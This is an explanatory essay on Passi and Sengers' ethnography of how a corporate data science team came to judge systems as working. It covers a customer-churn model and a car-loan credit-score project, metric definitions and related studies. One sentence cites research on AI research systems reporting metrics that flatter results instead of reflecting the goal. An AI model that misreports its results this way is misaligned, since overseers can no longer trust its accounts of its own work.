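# Passi and Sengers, "Making Data Science Systems Work": how a company decides that a system works

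## What the study asked, how it was done and what it found

A data science system is software that uses statistical models of past data to sort, rank or predict things. Companies use such systems to guess, for example, which customers will leave or which sales enquiries deserve a call. *Making data science systems work*, by Samir Passi and Phoebe Sengers (Big Data & Society, 2020), examines how people in a company come to regard one of these systems as working, including who decides and by what standard. It draws on six months of ethnography with a corporate data science team. Ethnographers study a group by taking part in and observing its daily life over a long period, taking notes and interviewing people.

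Passi and Sengers argue that whether a data science system works depends on people's discretionary work as well as on its technical design. Discretionary work means making choices by judgment where no rule settles them. In the project they followed, people negotiated which tasks to give the system, how it should work, and which test to judge it by. Passi and Sengers trace how, why and how far the system finally worked back to those negotiations. "Working" in this sense is a judgment by people in an organisation that a system does what it should well enough.

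This account is based on the article's abstract, in which Passi and Sengers mention one corporate project without identifying it. Two companion papers, which Passi wrote with other colleagues, describe particular projects at length, one to predict which customers would cancel a service and one to find car-loan applicants whom dealers would finance.

An invented example shows how the three negotiations differ and how they affect one another. Suppose a firm wants software to sort customer complaints. It has to decide whether the software should send each complaint to the right department or pick out the urgent ones. It also has to decide whether the software should read only the text or the customer's history as well, and whether it should make decisions or only suggest them. The firm could then judge the result by how closely it matches the way clerks sorted past complaints, by the time it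 saves, or by whether fewer customers complain twice. If managers choose the clerks' past sorting as the standard, the software can never score better than the clerks, even if it sorts complaints better, because every difference from their decisions counts as an error.

### The three findings

Passi and Sengers found that existing technologies are essential reference points when people determine how and whether a system works. People usually compare a system with the spreadsheet they have now or a competitor's product, rather than judging it in the abstract. The same model can look impressive beside the spreadsheet and weak beside the product, so the judgment depends a good deal on which comparison people choose.

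In a recent Brazilian case, a point of comparison became a standard. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, reconstructed 15 months of work on software that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for the national participation platform, which holds over 60,000 of them. At first, nobody had said whose list of themes the software should follow. When the team asked for one, it was offered, as a suggestion, a vocabulary used across the federal administration. The team began by comparing the software's topics with this vocabulary and ended up judging them against it. The vocabulary had official standing and matched the terms managers use to report on policy, but it was distant from the language of the citizens who wrote the proposals. The parallel with Passi and Sengers is loose, since a vocabulary is not quite a technology, but the mechanism looks much the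 same.

Passi and Sengers also report that as people resolve problems on the spot during development, they keep changing their understanding of how and whether the system works. For example, a team might replace a data source that turns out to be empty, or merge two categories that a model cannot tell apart. Each change is a sensible fix for the immediate problem, but it also slightly shifts what the system is for, and after enough of them people may be assessing the system against a goal that nobody stated at the start.

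The Brazilian team's records support this. Ferreira and colleagues identified 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work, only 40% of which had been formally recorded. Most had emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration work after modelling began. Something similar happens with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot that gives teaching advice. They watched developers and teaching experts work out together, as they went, what a good answer was. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, also found that people struggled to say what "good" output is. So the pattern is probably not limited to the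 techniques that companies used before 2020, though Ferreira's and Szymanski's studies each covered a single case, and neither case was commercial.

The last finding is that business goals affect how a system works, especially through the balance people negotiate between those goals and the aims of data science. A data science team may want the model with the fewest errors, while the managers and analysts who will use the results may want something their staff can act on by the end of the quarter. The company may then choose a slightly worse model that is ready in time and that people understand. In Brazil, political considerations took the place of business goals, and acceptance depended on technical measures, the judgment of subject experts and political assessment. The people involved had no shared threshold for "good enough", and nobody had tested whether the results were useful in practice.

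The study describes how people reached a judgment in one project. It does not show that the judgment was wrong or that a different negotiation would have produced a better system.

Passi and Sengers end with advice for researchers in critical data studies, the field that examines data practices as social practices. They recommend studying the organisational and cultural side of data science, as well as the third-party platforms beneath these systems. A company that rents a speech-recognition service, for example, cannot inspect its model, and the supplier may change that model without asking. Part of how the system should work is then settled outside the team's negotiations, and a researcher who watches only the team will miss it. Passi and Sengers also ask researchers to engage with practitioners' own ideas of how systems can and should work, which means talking to the builders while they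 still have choices rather than criticising a finished product.

### An older idea about machines that work

The claim that people make a system work resembles an earlier argument in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and technology take shape in society. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) criticised historians of technology for treating a product's success as if it needed no explanation. One of their examples was Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. Histories of plastics often presented its success as the result of its good technical properties. Yet for some ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, few people recognised its potential, and the market for synthetic plastics got worse during the First World War. Its prospects changed in 1918, when war stocks of phenol, an ingredient, were dumped on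 the market, making Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker doubted that anyone could say whether it would have become prominent without that. They concluded that a product's success has to be explained and cannot serve as the explanation.

Bijker (1990), in *Do not despair*, restated the point by arguing that a machine works because the groups concerned with it accept it, and that its working does not cause its success. The high-wheeled bicycle was a dangerous, non-working machine by one account and a macho machine that worked well by another, and riders who wanted a macho machine bought it. Klein and Kleinman (2002) summarise the consequence in *The Social Construction of Technology*: groups may define a working technology differently, and design stops when every group accepts that the technology works for it.

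Bijker (2010), in *How is technology made?*, says that the approach is relativist only in method and takes no position on what technology really is, so it does not claim that a bridge stands up because people agree that it does. Brey explains in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that researchers using this method stay impartial about a machine's real properties, and so do not use them to explain why one design beat another. This is a severe restriction for predictive software, since people often accept or reject a model partly because of its measured error rate. Passi and Sengers make the weaker claim that discretionary work *also* makes a system work, which leaves the technical design in the explanation. Passi and Sengers's ideas resemble those of Pinch and Bijker, but the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing.

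Klein and Kleinman objected instead that the older approach tends to assume that all the relevant groups are present and roughly equal. A researcher who finds groups by asking participants whom to speak to next may never hear of the people nobody invited. If one group has the power to impose its idea of "working", calling the result a "consensus" hides that power. The same concern applies to any study done from inside a company.

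### Inside the company

Two companion papers describe the fieldwork in detail. According to Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, Passi worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media company that owned more than 100 other companies. The core data science team had eight to eleven members, including Passi. The research produced more than 50 interviews and more than 400 pages of notes. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the same dates and figures but use a different pseudonym for the company. It seems safe to infer from the shared author, length and setting that the "six months" in the article with Sengers are the same six months.

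Passi applied for the job in the ordinary way, went through technical interviews, and told the interviewers that the main purpose was research. The company's legal and human resources departments vetted the paperwork. Each participant signed a consent form and could withdraw at any point, or agree to appear in the field notes but refuse an interview. The company could decide which data the researchers collected, but the researchers alone analysed the material. They replaced all names with pseudonyms. They also agreed not to copy datasets or proprietary code, so readers cannot rerun a model or check a score and have to rely on what Passi saw and what people said.

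Holding a real job opened doors. After about four weeks, colleagues talked to Passi mostly about technical problems and current work, and after about two months Passi was leading two projects, neither of which appears in the companion papers. An outside observer would have had trouble following those conversations, or being present for them. Familiarity had a cost, however. When Passi asked data scientists to explain everyday tasks for the record, they were surprised that a colleague needed to ask. (The researcher in the chatbot study kept more distance: Szymanski and colleagues report that she joined the team's meetings but deliberately took no ownership of its deliverables.)

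Business staff were harder to interview because they saw Passi as one of the data scientists and softened their criticism. They said that "your team did its best", or that perhaps the fault was on their own side. Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview and promise that no complaint would reach the technology chief or the data science team. They presumably still held back some criticism, so their praise in these papers is weaker evidence than their open disappointment. The interviewees were data scientists, project and product managers, business analysts and executives. Passi and Jackson list no customers among them, so the interviews provide evidence about how people inside the company judged its systems, but hardly any about how those systems affected people outside it.

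### Models, targets and the counting of errors

People in such a company usually argue over a model. Passi and Jackson use "model" to mean the result of applying an algorithm (a general statistical or computational method) to a particular dataset.

A model's target variable is the quantity it is built to predict. Often the thing people care about hasn't been measured, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" salespeople. No dataset records "good" directly, so the employer may settle for predicted sales figures. Turning a broad goal like this into a question that can be answered with a model is called problem formulation.

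A proxy can also make a model's test results misleading. Police data, for instance, record arrests, which are a racially biased measure of crime. Passi and Barocas point out that if developers train and test a model on arrests, the score measures how well it predicts arrests. Further testing on the same kind of data can't show how well it predicts crime.

Once there is a target, each yes-or-no prediction has one of four outcomes. Take a model that flags customers who are likely to cancel:

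- True positive (TP): the model flags a customer, who cancels.
- False positive (FP): the model flags a customer, who stays.
- True negative (TN): the model leaves a customer unflagged, who stays.
- False negative (FN): the model leaves a customer unflagged, who cancels.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 customers will cancel. The model flags 80 customers, and 40 of them cancel. That gives 40 true positives, 40 false positives, 60 false negatives and 860 true negatives.

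| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/80 = 50% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of all true cases that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/100 = 40% |
| Specificity | Share of all negative cases that the model leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 860/900 ≈ 96% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all cases that the model gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 900/1,000 = 90% |

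A model that flagged nobody would also have an overall accuracy of 90%, because 900 customers stay, but it would find none of the customers who leave. A model that flagged everybody would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Developers can usually raise recall by flagging more people, but they lose some precision. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wasted phone call and a lost customer cost the company, and the formulas don't include either amount.

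In the project on customers who cancel, the data science team used "accuracy" to mean what the table calls precision, so this "accuracy" could be low even if overall accuracy was high.

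## How a model that was mostly wrong came to be judged useful

The customers in that project bought online customer-management services from a subsidiary that Passi and Jackson call DeltaTribe. DeltaTribe had thousands of customers across the United States, in fields such as dentistry, veterinary medicine and the car trade, and it wanted to know which were likely to cancel. Businesses call these cancellations churn. When the fieldwork began, two data scientists had tried several approaches and settled on two models.

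One model used subscription records, such as which services each client had switched on. The company had kept these monthly for two years, which gave 24 datasets. The other model used records of what clients did, such as which parts of the software they opened and when. The company collected these every day but overwrote each day's records with the next day's. The subscription model had an "accuracy" of about 20% and the other about 30%, even though the subscription model had the longer history and both data scientists believed that more data was better. Martin, the director of data science, was disappointed in both models.

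Passi and Jackson explain in a footnote that accuracy here means precision, so even the better model was wrong about roughly seven of every ten clients it flagged. People on the project may not all have used "accuracy" this way. Daniel, the data science team's project manager, complained that when the team reported 90% accuracy, business staff thought this meant 90% confidence that the flagged customers would leave. If accuracy means precision, the business staff were about right, so the complaint makes sense only if Daniel meant overall accuracy. Passi and Jackson also switch to overall accuracy later, when they describe a score of 75% as success on three-quarters of the data.

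Parth, one of DeltaTribe's business analysts, had expected a "silver bullet" with 80 or 90% accuracy and took the low score as a sign of failure. It isn't clear which measure Parth meant. When few customers leave, 80% overall accuracy is much easier to reach than 80% precision.

Published results may encourage such hopes. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) audits a public dataset of 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company. The most-cited study using this dataset reports 99% overall accuracy; predicting that no customer will leave would score 73%. Ten standard methods averaged about 77% when Roy ran them correctly. They averaged 84% when Roy created artificial examples of leavers before setting aside the test customers, which leaked information about those customers into training. Roy thinks the most-cited studies may have made this mistake, but did not rerun the one that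 reports 99%.

### How the team came to accept the score

The scores did not improve as the project went on, but the team's disappointment faded. Its members argued that the scores were low because the problem was hard, not because the models were bad. One data scientist said that clients might leave to save money or because a boss told them to, and that nobody could know this from the data. Daniel thought it unreasonable to expect a model to predict human behaviour perfectly, and said that the business knew more with even bad results than it had before.

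Mismar, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention*, make the same argument about a mobile operator with tens of millions of subscribers and about 800 kinds of data on them. Their target was a score of 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They reached it only by setting aside about 3% of subscribers, whom they picked using knowledge of who had left. They say the operator could not achieve this score on all its subscribers.

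But churn is easier to predict for some businesses than for others. Researchers often score a model by the percentage of the time it ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, so guessing scores 50. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning* (2026) reports scores of about 69 for customers of Amazon and H&M, and about 90 for users of the beer-rating site RateBeer. A neural network in *RelBench v2* (2026) reached 94 on RateBeer. Definitions of leaving also vary. In the task descriptions in *RelAgent* (2026), an Amazon customer counts as lost after three months without a review, and an H&M customer after a week without a purchase.

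These scores are for shoppers and hobbyists, so they don't show what was possible with DeltaTribe's business clients. But they suggest that the general unpredictability of people isn't enough to explain a weak score. DeltaTribe's own models also suggest this. One scored 50% higher than the other using different data and a different algorithm, so human unpredictability can't have been the only reason the weaker one scored lower.

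The team also changed the form of the results. It had first labelled each customer as likely to leave or not, but later gave each a probability and delivered a list with the customers most likely to leave at the top. Martin compared it to a list of people who are going to die, and said that the business team should perhaps reach out to those with the highest probability. Martin said the aim was to de-emphasise the 30% and ask how such a low score could still be useful.

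People judge yes/no labels by counting how many are right, but they work through a ranked list from the top until they run out of time. If staff can call only 100 clients, the order is what matters to them, and the first 100 may well include a higher share of leavers than the whole list. However, Passi and Jackson give no figure for the top of the list, and changing the format did not by itself make any prediction more accurate.

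### The meeting with the analysts

On 9 June 2017 the data science team presented its results to Parth and a second analyst, Charles. It also showed them a feature-importance list, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions. Important inputs included whether a client had enabled email and voice services and how much the client used the platform. Martin asked whether the results matched the analysts' gut feeling. Charles said they definitely did, and that the company already focused on these things.

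Both analysts called the results useful within minutes. In an hour, performance measures came up once, and nobody inspected any customer accounts. Calling the results useful did not mean being satisfied with them, since Parth still spoke of shattered expectations four months later.

Parth asked why a feature that DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. Daniel replied that the company might already be acting on it. Suppose that clients who ignore email tend to leave, and that staff start calling these clients and persuade them to stay. In later data, ignoring email no longer predicts leaving, so a model gives it little weight. This can happen, but Charles had said that the company already focused on the features at the top of the list too, so by Daniel's reasoning those features should also have dropped. Perhaps the company had acted on some features more effectively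 than on others, but Passi and Jackson do not report that anyone checked. The model could hardly fail this test, because the analysts treated expected features as confirmation and had an explanation for any that were missing.

Other people have interpreted the same kinds of evidence differently. *Tempo* (2025) describes a hiring project in which human-resources experts worried that a model without the features they cared about might repeat undesirable past hiring patterns. Passi and Jackson mention another project at the company, in which business staff called a model a failure because its results completely matched existing knowledge and gave them "no new information".

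A match with intuition is some evidence that a model works, because a model that relies on an absurd input probably has a fault. But the analysts needed to know whether the right customers were on the list. A model can correctly learn that inactive customers leave more often and still be wrong about most of the inactive customers it flags.

The list can even mislead people about the inputs. In Roy's audit, all eight expected risk factors appeared in the top ten, but ninth place went to a customer's total charges, which are almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months. Removing that feature lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Checking individual cases would have been more direct. The data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) also compared predictions with expectations, but some went through particular cases with experts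 who could say whether a label was right.

Passi and Jackson distinguish two ways people in a company come to trust a system. In *algorithmic witnessing*, data scientists assess a model by retracing the technical steps and reproducing the results, which takes data science expertise. In *deliberative accountability*, people with different kinds of expertise judge the system together, each using their own criteria. Passi and Jackson argue that trustworthiness comes from a mix of the two.

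The June meeting was nearly all deliberation, which allowed the analysts to bring in things that no score includes, such as what the company was already doing to keep its clients. But they could not retrace the modelling, and the team's best evidence on whether the predictions were right, the 30%, hardly came up. At the end they agreed to run a pilot test to see whether using the results lowered the churn rate. Passi and Jackson do not report its outcome.

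### Three standards for one list

Jasper, DeltaTribe's technology chief, wanted high recall first and higher precision later, so that the company would reach everyone who was about to leave before it tried to cut down on wasted contacts. Jasper said the current approach was so inefficient that the company could improve it enormously without a perfect model.

The data science team tuned its models for specificity instead. It wanted to avoid spending money on customers who were going to stay, and thought this would serve both of Jasper's aims.

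Jasper illustrated the point with a hypothetical 2,700 customers contacted each month, of whom 500 would leave. The table treats those 2,700 as the whole customer base. Jasper's own examples were contacting everyone and contacting a list of 1,000 that includes all 500 leavers. The list of 300 is invented and has the same precision as DeltaTribe's better model.

| Customers flagged | Leavers found | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
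|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,700 | 500 | 18.5% | 100% | 0% | 18.5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 77% | 81.5% |
| 300 | 90 | 30% | 18% | 90% | 77% |
| Nobody | 0 | undefined | 0% | 100% | 81.5% |

Contacting everyone ties with the list of 1,000 for the highest recall but has the lowest specificity. Flagging nobody has the highest specificity and ties with the list that finds every leaver on overall accuracy. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns in general terms that the ranking of models can change with the metric and that a large majority class can make a model look better than it is.

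Specificity is also an odd choice for a team that wants to avoid wasted calls, because precision measures the waste directly. The list of 300 leaves out about 90% of the stayers, but there are 2,200 stayers, so it still includes 210 of them, more than twice the number of leavers on the list.

Whether 30% is good depends on the comparison, much as Passi and Sengers found that people judge a system against the technology they already have. The list of 300 makes better use of staff time than contacting everyone, because it takes 3.3 calls to reach each leaver instead of 5.4. But it misses 410 of the 500 leavers, which Jasper would not have accepted, and 30% is a failure against Parth's hope of 80 or 90%. The model's overall accuracy is 77%, which is close to what Parth wanted but lower than the accuracy of flagging nobody.

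The team compared the score with having no predictions at all, or, as Passi and Jackson put it, saw it as 30 more than zero. Zero is the wrong baseline because even a random list includes some leavers, and its precision will be about equal to the share of all customers who leave. With Jasper's figures, a random list of 300 would include about 56 leavers, against 90 for a model with 30% precision and 60 for one with 20%. The weaker model would then be hardly better than random selection. But if only 2% of customers were going to leave, 30% would be fifteen times the precision of a random list. Passi and Jackson don't give DeltaTribe's real churn rate, so a reader can't tell which case was closer to the truth.

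### When changing the metric is sound

People have good reason to change a metric that doesn't fit the decision they have to make. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) bases its approach on matching the metric to the decision. By that standard, Jasper's preference for recall makes sense if losing a client costs much more than making a call.

Roy worked through such a case, in which every flagged customer received a $50 offer and every departing customer the model missed cost the company 24 months of charges. On 1,409 test customers, the usual cut-off gave a precision of 65% and a recall of 51%, at a total cost of $311,496. The cheapest cut-off gave a precision of 35% and a recall of 99%, and cost $59,300. So a model can be the right one to use even when about two-thirds of the customers it flags weren't going to leave. This doesn't show that the model adds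 much, since sending the offer to all 1,409 customers would have cost $70,450.

The ranked list also has a good justification, because staff with limited time need to know whom to call first. But the new format needs a new test, such as the share of leavers among the first 100 names, and the team would have to be willing to accept a failing result.

A change of metric becomes an excuse when people choose the metric for the score it gives. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, makes a similar distinction between reporting the metrics that best reflect the goal and reporting those that flatter the results. The churn team falls somewhere in between. Its ranking suited the work, but Martin also openly described it as a way to play down the 30%. Passi and Jackson saw a wider habit at the company of breaking disappointing numbers into their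 parts but often taking good ones at face value. A score of 90% needs context just as a score of 30% does. A team can guard against this habit by agreeing on the metric and the pass mark before it sees any results.

All these metrics measure how well a model predicts, but DeltaTribe wanted fewer cancellations. Roy's calculation assumes that every leaver who gets the offer stays. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Segment Discovery*, tested something close to that assumption in a randomised experiment on messages promoting a company's services. The messages tended to do more harm than good among the customers a model scored as most likely to leave. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes a randomised study, led by the marketing researcher Eva Ascarza, of 65,000 South American mobile phone customers. Encouraging customers to switch to a different plan raised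 churn from 6% to 10%, perhaps because it made some of them notice how much they were spending. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) summarises her later argument that companies should choose customers by how well they respond to such efforts instead of by their risk of leaving.

DeltaTribe could call a random half of the clients on its list and leave the rest alone. The share of clients left alone who cancelled would measure the model's precision, and the difference in cancellation rates between the two halves would measure the effect of the calls. If DeltaTribe called everyone and watched the churn rate, it would not learn why the rate had changed.

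## How data problems changed the goal of a car-loan project

CarCorp, another subsidiary of the same parent company, also wanted to keep its clients, most of whom were car dealers. The dealers paid CarCorp for leads, which are the details of people looking for "special financing". These are car loans for people with short credit histories or low credit scores, roughly 300 to 600 on a scale that runs to 850. Brian, a project manager, thought dealers would stay if the leads were better, so he wanted to use data science to improve "lead quality".

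Passi and Barocas describe how this goal changed. Passi and Jackson, who call the company AutoServe, say more about the model and the argument it caused. The dates and quotations show that both papers describe the same project. For example, both quote a data scientist saying on 13 June 2017 that a dealer will "simply kill the deal" if the score is below 500. This section uses the names in Passi and Barocas, so Cliff, the director of data science, is the person called Martin in the churn project.

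### From good leads to scores above 500

People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and from there they settled on a narrower test, whether the person could get financing. This was easier to define, but it left out whether the person would buy from the dealer. None of the definitions that Passi and Barocas report included whether the loan would be good for the borrower.

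The next difficulty was that dealers had different approval rules, so one dealer might finance a person whom another would refuse. The teams therefore decided to match each person to the dealer most likely to finance them. This was probably closer to what dealers wanted than a single rating, but CarCorp now needed to know how each dealer made decisions before it could rate a lead.

CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but it mostly didn't know which people dealers had approved. Few dealers reported this because they had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without these records and told the business team to invest in collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

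The project's new goal was to predict people's credit scores. Dealers relied heavily on these scores, and CarCorp's own predictions of who could get financing improved when analysts added the scores they had. But a US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that made no lending decisions. CarCorp had scores for about 100,000 of its roughly one million leads, which came from business partners, lending agencies and applicants' own reports. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the missing scores, although its analysts had found this hard with traditional statistics. The new goal left out the differences between dealers, which were the original reason for matching leads to dealers.

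The scores also came as overlapping ranges. One supplier might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested dividing the scores at 500, because market research and word of mouth indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. Alex could now put 376–425 and 401–450 together as "below 500" without working out how they overlapped. The model's task was now to classify people by whether their score was above 500. This made labelling easier, but treated a person with a score of 490 the same as one with 310.

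Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get financing, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each substitution was reasonable, but a model could predict every credit score correctly and still be wrong about what a dealer would do, and a dealer could approve a loan and still not sell a car.

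There was also reason to doubt that a model could predict credit scores at all. Ron, a business analyst, explained why scores mattered by describing two people with the same age, income and housing payment but very different scores. A dealer could finance one and not the other, and CarCorp could not tell them apart. This is a good argument for obtaining credit scores, but a model would have to predict them from the same details that made the two people look alike.

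### The deleted band

Many of the people with known scores were in the 476–525 range, so nobody could tell whether they were above or below the cutoff of 500. Alex tried several ways of separating the two groups, but the models did little better than chance.

The team looked for more data. It tried free tax statistics on incomes and house affordability, but these were averages for whole postal areas, and none helped. It also considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau. Alex said the only way to know whether the data would help was to buy it. Alex read the description on Experian's website but was still not convinced, and the team decided not to buy the data.

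According to Passi and Jackson, Alex eventually reached an "accuracy" of 76% by deleting everyone in the 476–525 band. As in the churn project, this figure was precision, meaning that 76% of the people the model marked as above 500 were actually above 500. Alex admitted the solution was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward.

Leaving these people out of the training data was defensible, because a yes-or-no model can't learn from cases whose answer is unknown. But the model's 76% score didn't measure how well it did on people in the band. Passi and Barocas point out that mistakes near the line are especially costly in this business, which wants to find people just above it. CarCorp also couldn't leave out people in the band when it used the model, because it would need their credit scores to identify them, and the model's purpose was to supply missing credit scores.

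Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the new applicants whom the model marks as above 500 are in the band, and that the model is right for 50% of them. If it is still right for 76% of the others, its precision would fall to about 68% (0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 50%).

Even the 76% is hard to judge, because Passi and Jackson don't say what share of people in the test data were above 500. They compare it with a 50/50 chance instead. The churn scores also lacked a baseline.

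The team might have been able to test the model near the line. Passi and Barocas give an example of a supplier whose ranges run from 451 to 500 and from 501 to 550. If CarCorp had enough records with ranges like these, Alex could have reported a separate score for them.

Two weeks before the 13 June discussion, colleagues had stopped Alex from making a different change to the data. Alex had noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month and suspected an error, since people with that income shouldn't need special financing. Cliff and the parent company's technology chief disagreed, because someone with a good salary may have debts or a past bankruptcy. "Don't fix anything, please!" Cliff said. Anyone who knew the loan business could spot Alex's mistake, but to see what was wrong with the 76%, they had to compare the people in the test data with the people who would apply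 later.

A data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* did make such a comparison. They were building a model to flag general-clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic would use the model on everybody. The team couldn't solve this problem and dropped the project.

### The argument over explanation

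Alex's model was a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple calculations. Even the person who built one has difficulty saying why it gave a particular answer. CarCorp's business team saw a PowerPoint presentation with the numbers and the name of the technique. A project manager there said it felt less like evaluating a model than being asked "do you like these numbers?" The team didn't like the numbers, and when Alex tried to explain, the formulas soon became overwhelming.

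Alex thought it was "not that important" to understand how the model made its decisions, and compared the model to a child who learns to say "hi" back without anyone asking why. Cliff was willing to explain how the algorithm worked in general, with its strengths and weaknesses, but could not say why one customer got 0.9 and another 0.84, which is what most business staff wanted to know. Cliff proposed "implicit trust" in the model with "explicit verification" in a pilot test, which would show whether lenders thought the leads had improved. Cliff was prepared to call the project a failure if lenders saw no improvement.

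The business team refused even a pilot because it didn't trust the model enough without an explanation. DeltaTribe's analysts, by contrast, had agreed to pilot a model that scored only about 30%, after seeing its feature-importance list. A higher score was therefore not enough to get a model tried. The comparison doesn't prove that the list made the difference, because these were different people with different problems.

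Cliff had the better argument about how to test the model. A pilot would have used real applicants, including those in the deleted band, and would have measured what dealers thought of the leads, which was the original goal. The usual technical check, 10-fold validation, which Cliff mentioned, would not have found the problem. In this check, a team divides its data into ten parts, trains a model on nine of them and tests it on the tenth, repeating this for each part, so a band deleted beforehand is missing from every test.

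But the business team had reason to be careful, since a bad batch of leads could drive away the dealers CarCorp was trying to keep. It also needed some explanation before it could agree to a trial, though perhaps not of the neural network's calculations. It would have learned more about the risk from a plain statement that the data science team had left out everyone between 476 and 525. Passi and Jackson do not say whether the business team knew about the omission.

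### Three accounts of the failure

Passi and Jackson report that Alex went back to work on the model after the refusal. Passi and Barocas report that the project stopped two months after the discussion about Experian because it had made no usable progress. They mention neither the 76% nor the refusal.

Alex blamed the data. Ron thought that the business team had perhaps expected "magic" and that the problem itself was close to impossible. People came to CarCorp because they had trouble getting a loan, so its applicants were not a random sample. Ron argued that people with good credit are alike in paying their bills and having a steady income, but that bad credit has thousands of causes, such as gambling, divorce or past unstable income, and that CarCorp had no record of most of them. A model might distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed it to distinguish between people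 who nearly all had low scores.

Ron's point about the applicants is convincing, and it fits with Alex's complaint, because both concern missing information. But Passi and Barocas notice that Ron was explaining why CarCorp couldn't sort people around a score of 500, when the project had set out to improve leads for dealers. The main obstacle to that original goal was that dealers didn't share their decisions, a commercial problem that CarCorp might have solved by offering a discount in exchange for the records. By November, Ron was judging the project by its success at sorting credit scores, which is the kind of drift that Passi and Sengers describe.

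### What the choice of target meant for applicants

Passi and Barocas argue that the fairness of a system often depends as much on how people formulate the problem as on the model itself. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them. Under the rule of 500, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before.

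That seems to favour matching, but a matching model learns from dealers' past decisions. If a dealer had unfairly turned down a certain group, the model would send that dealer fewer of its members. Sorting by credit score might encourage dealers to consider people they would have overlooked. Passi and Barocas therefore say the choice depends on whether giving each person the best chance of a loan matters more than correcting dealers' existing biases.

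The case for the credit score is the weaker of the two. Using the score doesn't help people who score below 500, the argument assumes that credit scores don't have the same biases, and the dealer can still refuse the loan. But neither version went into use, so there is no evidence of how either would have affected applicants.

Passi and Barocas also discuss American universities that predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A university could spend $20,000 on a full year's tuition for one poor student, or give four richer students $5,000 each. If the four would otherwise have gone elsewhere, they bring in $240,000 over four years. The university could instead have asked how to admit the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate. It could not work that out by making its discount model more accurate.

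Nobody in the car-loan project openly debated its ethics, according to Passi and Barocas. The available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business influenced the project much more. This is understandable, because the decisions looked technical at the time. Alex needed consistent labels, and the analysts' shortcut provided them, but it also meant that people with scores below 500 would no longer count as good leads.

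### How other data scientists choose targets

*Measurement as Bricolage* suggests that such changes are common. It draws on interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, who mostly described projects from memory. (It gives the length of Passi and Barocas's fieldwork as eighteen months, though Passi and Barocas themselves report six.) The interviewees cared about validity, meaning whether a target measures what it is supposed to, but they balanced it against how well a model could predict the target, how simple the target was, whether it would work in other places, and what resources it needed.

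When a target did badly on one of these criteria, some interviewees replaced it with another. The paper calls this swapping. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was easier partly because the data already included closely related measurements that the model used as inputs. The interviewee accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

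The paper counts CarCorp's change of target as another case of swapping, and warns that swapping can lead to "standard erosion", in which a team gradually lowers one of its standards to meet another. Validity is especially at risk because no single number measures it. One interviewee would not continue with a project that scored below 70 on the ranking measure, where guessing scores 50, but interviewees were often flexible about validity. The paper recommends setting a minimum for each criterion before starting.

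Another method in the paper, called bridging, might have suited CarCorp better. An interviewee at an online learning company wanted to know how well students could read but had test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team predicted reading ability from how students did in an early lesson, then checked the predictions against the scores it had. CarCorp could have similarly checked how often the few dealers who shared their decisions approved people above and below 500. There may have been too few records to train a matching model but enough to test a simple rule. Passi and Barocas report no such check.

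Data scientists now often leave some of these choices to AI. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write code for predicting risk and checked the code for one mistake. Suppose a child-welfare hotline wants to predict which children will be at risk if nobody steps in. Its records include children who did well because it helped them. A model trained on all the records may rate similar children as low-risk and recommend against helping them. One remedy is to train only on children whose cases the hotline did not investigate, provided they are comparable to investigated children with the same recorded characteristics.

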